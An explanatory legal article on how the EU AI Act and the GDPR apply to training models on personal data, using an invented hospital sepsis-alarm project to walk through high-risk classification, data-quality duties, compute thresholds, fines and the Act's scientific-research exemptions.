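# The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and the research use of personal data in machine learning

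## The AI Act, the GDPR and how they fit together

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a handful of practices, places heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk (hiring software and medical devices, for example), requires openness about some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves the rest largely alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which developers build into many products. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers nearly everything an organisation does with information about living people, with or without AI. A researcher who trains a model on data about people has to deal with both laws, which begin to apply at different moments.

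The AI Act is now law, although much of the literature on the subject dates from 2021 to 2023 and discusses "the proposed AI Act". The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the 27 member states meet, adopted the final text in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it binds people and organisations directly in every member state. Its duties start in stages, and the heaviest have not started yet.

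Parliament and Council have already amended the AI Act once. On 19 November 2025 the Commission put forward two "omnibus" proposals, a term for single laws that change many others, as Rijo explained in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). One dealt almost entirely with the AI Act. Parliament and Council reached a deal on it on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its main effect is to delay most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations against treating it as a general pause, since the rules for general-purpose models and most of the transparency rules kept their dates. The other proposal, which would amend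 the GDPR, is still before Parliament.

### The terms of the AI Act

Most of the Act's duties concern AI systems. Article 3(1), which the law professor Philipp Hacker (2026) quotes in *AI in EU Law*, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An output can be a forecast, a text, a suggestion or a decision, as long as it can affect something outside the system, physical or online.

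Inference is the important part of that definition. A hospital monitor might sound an alarm when temperature and pulse both pass limits that a doctor typed in. Recital 12 of the Act (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles) excludes this kind of software because people alone wrote its rules. An alarm that has learned from past cases which combinations of readings come before trouble falls within the definition. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, even though these methods do infer, on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing. Hacker notes that the boundary with conventional software remains contested.

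An AI model is the trained component of an AI system, typically a file of numerical weights, that turns inputs into outputs. Under recital 97, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. General-purpose models are the only models for which the Act sets out a full set of duties. A model that can only detect fractures in X-rays is subject to few duties until someone builds it into a working system.

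The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under the provider's own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Neither role depends on making money. One organisation can hold both, as a university does when it builds an essay-marking tool and uses it in its own courses.

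Placing on the market means first supplying a system or a general-purpose model in the EU, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. A free download can count if it is part of a commercial activity. Putting into service applies only to systems. It means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Putting into service doesn't require a commercial activity, so the university with the marking tool puts it into service on the day its lecturers begin to mark with it, even though it hasn't sold the tool to anyone.

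### The terms of the GDPR

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, personal data is any information about a human being whom someone has identified or could identify. A record without a name is still personal data if someone could realistically work out whom it concerns, say by matching a rare diagnosis with an admission date. The GDPR protects only living people, so it does not cover the records of the many people in a dataset on a deadly disease who have since died, though national law and medical confidentiality may still protect them.

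Researchers often replace names with codes and store the key separately, which is pseudonymisation under the GDPR. The coded records remain personal data for whoever holds the key, but may not be personal data for a recipient without it. Rijo reports that the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". To treat the records as non-personal, the recipient has to show that it has no realistic way of finding out who the people are.

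Processing covers any operation on personal data, including collecting, storing, sorting, consulting, using, sharing and deleting it. Training a model on the data is also processing, but it usually comes after other processing has taken place. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the body in which the national data protection authorities agree on guidance. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) treat the collection, storage, organisation and retrieval of scraped personal data as processing in their own right, whatever a developer does with the data afterwards.

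The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data is processed, and is responsible for that processing. Organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers. An organisation that handles data only on a controller's instructions, as a cloud host typically does, is a processor and has fewer duties. These roles depend on the facts, even if a contract assigns them differently. Where several organisations contribute to one training dataset, the EDPB calls for a case-by-case analysis.

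The roles defined in the AI Act do not correspond one-to-one with those in the GDPR. A company that sells hiring software for employers to run on their own computers is a provider under the AI Act, but it may never handle applicants' data and so may not be a controller of that data under the GDPR. The employer is both a deployer and a controller. The company may well have been the controller of the old job applications it used to train the software.

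### Release and collection

Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a guide for the privacy association IAPP, traces the difference between the two laws to their design. The AI Act is a product safety regulation with an added concern for individual rights, while the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. Product safety laws, such as those for toys and lifts, mostly take effect when the product reaches somebody. The AI Act's duties likewise mostly apply when a provider releases a system or a general-purpose model, or when a deployer uses a system. The GDPR applies from the first collection of personal data, which may come years before there is any model to release, for as long as anyone keeps the data.

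| | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Object | AI systems and general-purpose AI models | Processing of personal data |
| Usual starting point | Placing on the market, putting into service, or use | First collection of personal data |
| Who answers | Provider, deployer | Controller and, for some duties, processor |
| Who enforces | Market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office | Data protection authorities |
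| Treatment of research | Two exemptions that take work outside the Act | Lighter rules on some points, no general exemption |

The AI Act applies mostly once a system is released, but some of its duties concern work that a developer did long before then. Article 10, for instance, sets quality requirements for the data that go into a high-risk system. These requirements bind the provider of the finished product, but a team that kept no record of where its training data came from will find them hard to meet afterwards. The Act can also apply before anything is on sale if a system is tested on real people outside the laboratory.

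Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act's rights and obligations, and the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. The 2024 text has two narrow reservations. One concerns sensitive data that developers need in order to find and correct bias, and the AI Omnibus has since changed the rules on this. The other concerns the reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test programmes. Under Recital 10, providers and deployers keep all their duties as controllers or processors, the people whose data is processed keep all their rights, and the data protection authorities keep their powers. Recital 63 adds that the Act should not be read as a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides one.

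In summary proceedings in 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne nonetheless drew a conclusion about the GDPR from the AI Act. It had to decide whether Meta could train AI on its users' data, which inevitably included sensitive data such as facts about health or religion. By Hacker's account, the court reasoned that the legislators wanted Europe to lead in AI and knew that generative AI needs huge amounts of data and that web scraping always risks collecting sensitive facts. Since they still wrote no special permission for such training into the Act, the court concluded that they cannot have thought it unlawful. Hacker calls the judgment "spectacularly misguided" and thinks none of this reasoning survives serious scrutiny. The wording of Article 2(7) supports Hacker. If the legislators expressly left the GDPR unchanged, one would expect the Act to contain no special permission for training,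 and the lack of one is not evidence of what the GDPR permits.

The AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before release. A project that qualifies for either exemption must still comply with the GDPR if it uses personal data. Conversely, a company that trains a high-risk system entirely on simulated patients may have no GDPR duties during training but the full set of AI Act duties once it sells the product.

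### The hospital case

An invented case lets us test each rule on the same facts. A university hospital in an EU member state and a software company want to predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. Their agreement describes the project as a scientific study and gives the company the right to develop a product from the results. The partners then take five steps.

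1. Gathering records. The hospital extracts the records of past patients from its files: vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, medication and doctors' notes. The patients gave this information in order to receive care, and nobody asked them about AI. The hospital replaces names and patient numbers with codes, keeps the key and gives the company a copy of the coded records.
2. Training. Hospital researchers and company engineers together train a neural network on the records. From a patient's latest measurements it calculates the risk that sepsis will develop within hours. It can do nothing else.
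3. The ward test. The team connects the model to the monitors on one ward and adds a screen for the staff. For some months nurses and doctors see its warnings about the patients in front of them and can act on them.
4. Publication. The team publishes a paper on the results and puts the model's weights and code on a public website, where anyone can download them free of charge.
5. Sale. The company builds a finished product around the model and sells it to other hospitals under its own name, for use in everyday care.

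Steps two to five use the same weights, but almost all the legally relevant circumstances change: who uses the model, on whom, for what purpose and with what commercial interest. Health data are involved from the first step, well before there is anything that would count as a system under the AI Act.

### The GDPR Omnibus proposal in December 2026

The GDPR rules that apply to this case may change. The second of the Commission's two proposals of November 2025, COM(2025) 837, has not become law, but it would amend the GDPR along with the EU's rules on cookies, data sharing and cybersecurity. Its official short name is the Digital Omnibus, but "GDPR Omnibus proposal" is clearer because the AI Omnibus was part of the same package. The proposal would affect machine learning by narrowing the definition of personal data, confirming that developing AI can count as a "legitimate interest" that justifies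 processing, and adding an exception for sensitive data in AI development.

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament and Council each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text in meetings known as trilogues. A Council vote on its position, due on 29 June, fell through because of disagreement over the content, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026). The member states reached agreement on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they refused to change the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had also objected to that change. On AI training, the member states kept the Commission's direction and added safeguards and clarifications.

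Parliament has no position yet. Its committees on industry and on civil liberties share responsibility for the file, and their first draft report came out on 13 July (Tar, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, 2026). The draft left some issues open because the political groups could not agree on them, according to *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* by the digital rights network EDRi. Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts alone, according to *Ranking* by noyb, a campaign group that opposes most of the reform. In the latest news, from 7 December, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, which supports the reform, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that negotiations in Parliament had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

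Trilogues cannot start until Parliament settles its position, so a quick change in the law is unlikely. In March 2026, Hacker still considered enactment possible that summer. The AI Omnibus gives a rough idea of the fastest realistic pace. It took four months from Parliament's position in late March to entry into force in late July, and the negotiators had a hard deadline, because the high-risk duties they wanted to postpone would otherwise have started on 2 August. The GDPR amendments have no such deadline. Even at the same speed, they could hardly take effect before spring 2027, so it makes sense to plan new projects under the GDPR as it stands.

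### The joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB said in 2025 that they were drafting joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law interact. There was no sign of an adopted text by early December 2026. The introduction to Fazlioglu's map of the subject, updated on 28 October, cites a study for the European Parliament but no joint guidelines. The guidelines would not bind the courts, but data protection authorities would probably follow them. They could also clarify questions that Article 2(7) leaves open, such as how a provider's risk assessment under the AI Act relates to a controller's under the GDPR.

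Until they appear, researchers have to work out the answer from the two laws and from EDPB guidance on narrower subjects. The nearest recent example is the web scraping guidelines of July 2026, which are of limited help in a case like the hospital's. They are a draft for public consultation, and they cover only private bodies that collect data from the internet to train generative AI.

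## What the AI Act requires of developers and deployers

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, summarises the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording in force since July.

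Article 4 applies to nearly everybody. It requires providers and deployers to support "AI literacy" among their staff, meaning the knowledge people need to use a system sensibly. Before the AI Omnibus, they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For the sepsis project, a short course on what the risk score means and how often it is wrong would be a good start.

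### Banned practices

Article 5 bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified disadvantage, and predicting from someone's profile or personality alone that they will commit a crime. Nobody may build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, or use biometric data to infer an individual's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation. The police may use live face recognition in public places only within narrow exceptions.

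Researchers are most likely to run into the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education. A university would break it by installing software in its lecture halls to read boredom from students' faces. The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, so a hospital could use similar software to spot panic attacks.

The AI Omnibus added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. They can also apply to a laboratory that releases an image generator built for other purposes. The provider breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests cleaning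 the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Which safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, including whether it is open source. Medical simulations of a patient's anatomy remain lawful with the patient's explicit consent.

None of these bans touches a sepsis alarm.

### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can become high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the use it serves.

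Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before release, rather than allow the manufacturer to certify it alone.

Under Article 6(2), an AI system can be classed as high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A university's essay-marking tool is covered because the list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes.

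Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that checks whether applicants to a degree course have attached all their certificates would probably qualify. A listed system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk, so software that ranks the applicants would not be exempt. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database before release.

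Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Anyone who relies on those examples should check that they come from the final text and not a consultation draft. Even final guidelines do not bind the courts, so a provider has to start from Article 6 and the annexes.

On that basis, the company's sepsis system is high-risk. Software that warns of a disease in individual patients is a medical device, and the Medical Devices Regulation is on the list in Annex I. Under Rule 11 of that regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Devices in class IIa or above need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The exact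 class affects how thorough the assessment is, but not whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act.

Article 6(1) might apply differently to a hospital that builds the same software only for its own patients. The Medical Devices Regulation exempts devices that hospitals make and use in-house from assessment by a notified body, provided the hospital meets certain conditions. If it does, the software seems not to meet the second half of Article 6(1). The exemption would end once the system was sold to other hospitals.

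The system could also come under Annex III, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". An alarm about patients already on a ward doesn't obviously count as triage, but it would if the company also marketed the system to emergency departments for deciding who to treat first. Article 6(3) would not exempt it, since predicting a person's health from their data is profiling. Classification under Annex III adds duties for the hospitals and may bring the start date forward by eight months, so the company should word its sales material carefully.

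Under the AI Omnibus, systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes are not safety components, but a system counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that dims a bedside monitor at night so that patients can sleep is meant for comfort, but a fault could black out the screen during an emergency. Article 6(1b) expressly overrides the exclusion, so the software would count as a safety component unless the monitor's design makes such a fault harmless.

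### Risk management

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, and the provider is responsible for meeting all of them. A research team that never releases anything will usually have no such duties, but a partner that later turns the team's model into a product will depend on the team's records.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them under normal use and likely misuse, and reduces them until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a sepsis alarm, the risks include missed cases, unnecessary antibiotics and nurses who stop reacting after too many false warnings. The provider must also consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

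Article 9(8) requires the tests to use metrics and thresholds that the provider set in advance. In many machine learning papers, the researchers instead plot the model's performance on the test data and then choose the threshold that looks best. The sepsis team should decide before testing that the alarm must, for example, catch 85% of cases with no more than one false warning per ten patient-days. This is similar to registering a clinical trial protocol.

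### Training data

Article 10 affects earlier stages of research than the Act's other requirements do. It covers the data used for training, validation (tuning the model during development) and final testing. Under Article 10(3), all three datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These qualities are judged against the system's intended purpose. Article 10 sets no minimum number of records or maximum error rate.

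Whether data are relevant depends first on what they measure. A hospital may have entered "sepsis" in a patient's file because a doctor diagnosed it or because it was the correct billing code for the stay. A model trained on billing codes learns to predict those codes rather than sepsis itself. Article 10(2) requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data represent and to document how they labelled and cleaned them. Providers must also record where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection, which in this example was the patients' own care.

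Representativeness depends on where the system will be used and on which patients. Records from a university hospital cover many transplant and cancer patients, and its laboratory may return results within an hour. A small rural hospital has different patients and slower results. Article 10(4) requires the data to reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of use, as far as the purpose requires. Under Article 42(1), providers who train and test on data from that setting are presumed to comply with this requirement. The company could rely on this presumption for sales to similar university hospitals, but would have to collect more data before relying on it for rural ones.

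Providers must then look for biases that could harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them. This can take a great many records. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, tend to read too high on dark skin, so a model that relies on them could miss sepsis in some patients. Suppose that the alarm catches 85% of all cases, that 2% of ward patients develop sepsis, and that the team has records of 1,000 patients with dark skin. About 20 of them will have had sepsis. If the alarm catches 14, its success rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, and the team can't tell a serious defect from bad luck. With 10,000 such patients and 140 catches out of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%, and the defect is plain. (A check of this kind may need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin,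 for which Article 4a sets separate conditions.)

The GDPR's data minimisation rule seems to conflict with Article 10 of the AI Act. The rule, Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. A lawyer who reads only the last part of it will ask the team to use fewer patients' data, even if an engineer who has read only Article 10 wants the hospital's entire archive.

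I think the AI Act and the GDPR mostly don't conflict over the number of patients, because both refer to a purpose and the GDPR also requires adequate data.

A dataset is inadequate for building a safe alarm if it is too small to show that the alarm fails for dark-skinned patients. The team can support its figure by doing a calculation like the one above, or by training on increasingly large samples until the results stop improving.

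The conflict is more serious over the details held on each patient. Engineers like to include every available field in case it proves useful, which minimisation forbids. The team can begin with the vital signs and laboratory values that doctors already link to sepsis, and add doctors' notes only if a trial on a small sample shows a real gain. It can also satisfy both laws by narrowing the intended purpose, since an alarm for adults on general wards needs no records of children or of women in labour.

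Article 10 binds the provider of a high-risk system, so researchers with no product in view can't cite it as the reason they need more data. They have to justify the amount by their scientific purpose. If the research leads to a product years later, the notified body may ask for full access to the training and test data where it needs them. If the data don't meet the requirements, the company must retrain the model before it applies again. Yet the GDPR does not allow anyone to keep identifiable data indefinitely in case an assessor asks for them. Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but this covers descriptions of the datasets, not the patient records themselves. One workable arrangement is for the company to delete its copy after training while the hospital, which keeps patient files for care anyway, preserves the exact instructions for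 extracting the dataset again.

### Documentation, human control and accuracy

Article 11 requires technical documentation before release. Annex IV lists its contents, including the design choices and their rationale, the computing resources, the origin of the data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. A research team that keeps a good laboratory notebook will have most of this information, but a folder of unnamed model versions will be of little use to a company preparing the documentation.

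Article 12 requires the sepsis system to log events automatically. It should record the time of each warning, the readings that triggered it and the model version, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened if the system misses a case.

Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate. For researchers, this means reporting results by age, sex and type of ward as well as overall.

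Article 14, on human oversight, requires that staff be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider also has to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. On the ward, the screen could show which readings raised the score, and a nurse should be able to dismiss a warning easily. An interface that orders antibiotics automatically would be much harder to justify.

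Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider must address feedback loops. For example, when a correct sepsis warning leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the record looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on such records learns not to flag the kind of patients it helped. The team therefore needs to record treatments as well as outcomes.

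The provider also needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment and a CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. Makers of medical devices already have similar procedures and may combine the paperwork. Some requirements may be reduced further, because Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws such as the one on medical devices already give equal protection.

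### What deployers have to do

A hospital that buys the finished system for everyday care is its deployer. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must also make sure the data suit the system's intended purpose, so a hospital that switches to a different brand of blood test can't assume the alarm still works.

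The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the alarm presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately.

Employers have to tell workers in advance if they will be "subject to" a high-risk system at work. Nurses who read a system's warnings about patients are users of it, and it is doubtful whether they are also subject to it. They would be if managers used the system's logs to rate how quickly each nurse responds, because Annex III lists monitoring workers' performance as a high-risk use.

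Article 27 also requires some deployers, chiefly public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harms are likely, how people will oversee it and what they will do if those harms occur. Since the AI Omnibus, they may reuse or refer to parts of their data protection impact assessment under the GDPR.

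This duty applies only to systems in Annex III. A public hospital that uses the alarm on its wards therefore doesn't need the assessment if the alarm is high-risk only as a medical device. If the hospital uses a version for emergency triage, it must do the assessment and tell patients that the system is helping to make decisions about them. Article 86 would also give those patients a right to an explanation of decisions with significant adverse effects, unless other EU law already provides one. Under the Act, the hospital oddly has weaker duties towards patients on its wards than towards those in the emergency department, even though both versions use the same weights.

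### Transparency duties

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people who are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

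The law firm COBALT notes that the Commission has published guidelines on these duties and that a voluntary code covers the marking of AI-generated content. Article 50 requires little for the sepsis system, which shows a numerical risk to trained staff. If the company adds a feature that drafts a paragraph for the patient's file, it will have to consider the marking duty, which has exceptions for standard editing help and for output that does not substantially alter the user's input.

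### General-purpose models and the compute test

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and give useful information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

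Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models by their generality, which is hard to measure. The Commission therefore included a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines. A model is likely to count if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An operation here is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication.

For the usual kind of language model, a good estimate is:

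compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it reads in training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training procedure works out the correction. The results for some typical sizes are:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Result |
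|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Below 10²³ |
| 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | Above 10²³ |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁵ |

A model with 7 billion parameters reaches the computing threshold when trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Reaching the threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computing was used to train it. The sepsis model is not general-purpose either, because it can only calculate one kind of risk.

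Researchers more often adapt an existing model than train one from scratch. Under the same guidelines, they become providers of a new general-purpose model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the second row, that would mean training on another 5 trillion tokens, far more than any hospital's notes contain.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 presumes that a model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk, meaning harm that could spread widely through the EU. The Commission can change the figure, but the amended text that Osborne Clarke published on 30 July 2026 still has 10²⁵. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model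 is an exception to the presumption.

Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Providers can follow a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires providers to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power.

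### Start dates

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generators already on the market before August 2026 |
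| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |

The European Union said it delayed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were not in place on time. The rules will apply to the sepsis system, as a medical device, from 2 August 2028. The text doesn't specify which date prevails if the system also does emergency triage, so the company would be wise to prepare for December 2027.

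Under Article 111(2), systems already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect must meet them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells its alarm in 2027 could therefore avoid Articles 9 to 15 as long as it doesn't significantly change the design, although the law on medical devices would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act doesn't define "public authority", so it is unclear whether that covers every public hospital.

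### Maximum fines

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Main duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems; transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two amounts. Suppose a large company with a turnover of €2 billion sells the sepsis system in 2029 without meeting Article 10. The maximum is €60 million, because three per cent of its turnover is more than €15 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower amount under Article 99, so a firm with a turnover of €40 million would face at most €1.2 million. The actual fine depends on the gravity of the breach, the harm, any negligence and what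 the company did to put things right.

The university hospital may face no fine, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. Member states also have to set their own penalty for a deployer that skips the fundamental rights impact assessment, because Article 27, which requires it, is not on the list of duties that carry the €15 million maximum.

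## The exemption for AI built only for scientific research

If Article 2(6) covers a research team's work, the team is exempt from every duty described so far and from the Act's bans. The article excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, from the Act if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which somebody "specifically developed" them and put them into service. No authority grants the exemption in advance, so the team decides for itself whether it qualifies and bears the risk of being wrong.

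The Act's other research exemption, Article 2(8), covers work on any AI, commercial or academic, until someone releases the result or puts it to use. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI research* that Article 2(6) is for research tools that are already finished and in service. For example, education researchers could build software that scores essays and use it for ten years to study how children's writing develops. Essay scoring is on the high-risk list, but the researchers have no duties under the Act as long as no teacher or pupil receives the scores.

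### The wording of Article 2(6)

The word "specifically" excludes from the exemption tools made for another purpose that scientists later found useful. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, Pistillo (2026) takes the word to mean that the developer must have made the system or model expressly for research.

The requirement that research be a system's only purpose is hard to apply when plans change. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a hospital team that starts developing a system to detect melanoma in patients but decides halfway through to finish it purely as a research tool. Taken literally, the wording excludes this system from the exemption, because research was not its only purpose from start to finish. They think this would be illogical and class the case as unclear. It would make more sense to judge the system by its finished version. If the team retrained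 the model and rewrote the documentation for research, it has developed a research system, whatever it first planned, but putting a new label on a finished diagnostic product would not be enough.

The exemption applies only if the system still has a research purpose when it is put into service. If a hospital's research unit develops a lung cancer detector and then introduces it into routine care, that use is not exempt. Article 2(6) doesn't mention placing on the market. Wernick and Meding (2026) conclude in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms of Major AI Conferences* that the exemption covers only putting into service, so publishing a research model raises separate questions.

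"Sole purpose" is the hardest condition to meet. A purpose is something people aim at, so the mere chance that someone will later find a use for a model is not a purpose. If it were, hardly any medical research would qualify. A signed right to turn the model into a product is much better evidence of a purpose beyond research. Article 2(6) uses the plain word "purpose" rather than the defined term "intended purpose", but an authority would probably still start from documents, such as the grant application, the contract with any partner and the ethics protocol. Meszaros and colleagues warn that original intentions are hard to prove and that many researchers can't tell whether their work will have applications. A dated protocol makes those intentions easier to prove.

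A team may build a tool only for research and find three years later that hospitals would pay for it. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether the tool then loses its exemption retroactively. The better answer is that it doesn't, because the Act's duties begin with release or use and the earlier research use was lawful when it took place. From the first sale, however, the seller has all the duties of a provider. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, call it practically impossible to check a trained model back to its origin. They are probably right about a laboratory that kept no records, which would have to train the model again. A laboratory with records could do the check, though it would be tedious.

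The exemption covers AI systems and models "including their output". The Act can apply to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, but a laboratory in Boston can send an exempt model's predictions to colleagues in Lyon without becoming subject to the Act. The exemption also seems to let psychologists show volunteers computer-generated faces without the machine-readable marking that Article 50 normally requires. It is very unlikely to cover a risk score that a doctor uses to treat a patient, because the system would then serve a purpose other than research.

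### Scientific and product-oriented research

The Act defines neither scientific research nor "product-oriented research", which recital 25 contrasts with it. By Pistillo's reading, a tool for product-oriented research qualifies only for the exemption for work before release, so the Act applies as soon as a company puts the tool into service, even if only its own staff use it.

Other EU laws offer limited help. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, writes that no EU instrument defines research in its operative provisions, and that the GDPR Omnibus proposal would add a definition to the GDPR. REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, does contain a definition, however, and Pistillo uses it to interpret the AI Act. Under REACH, scientific research and development means experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year.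 Product and process research is work related to developing a product or further developing a substance, and may take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

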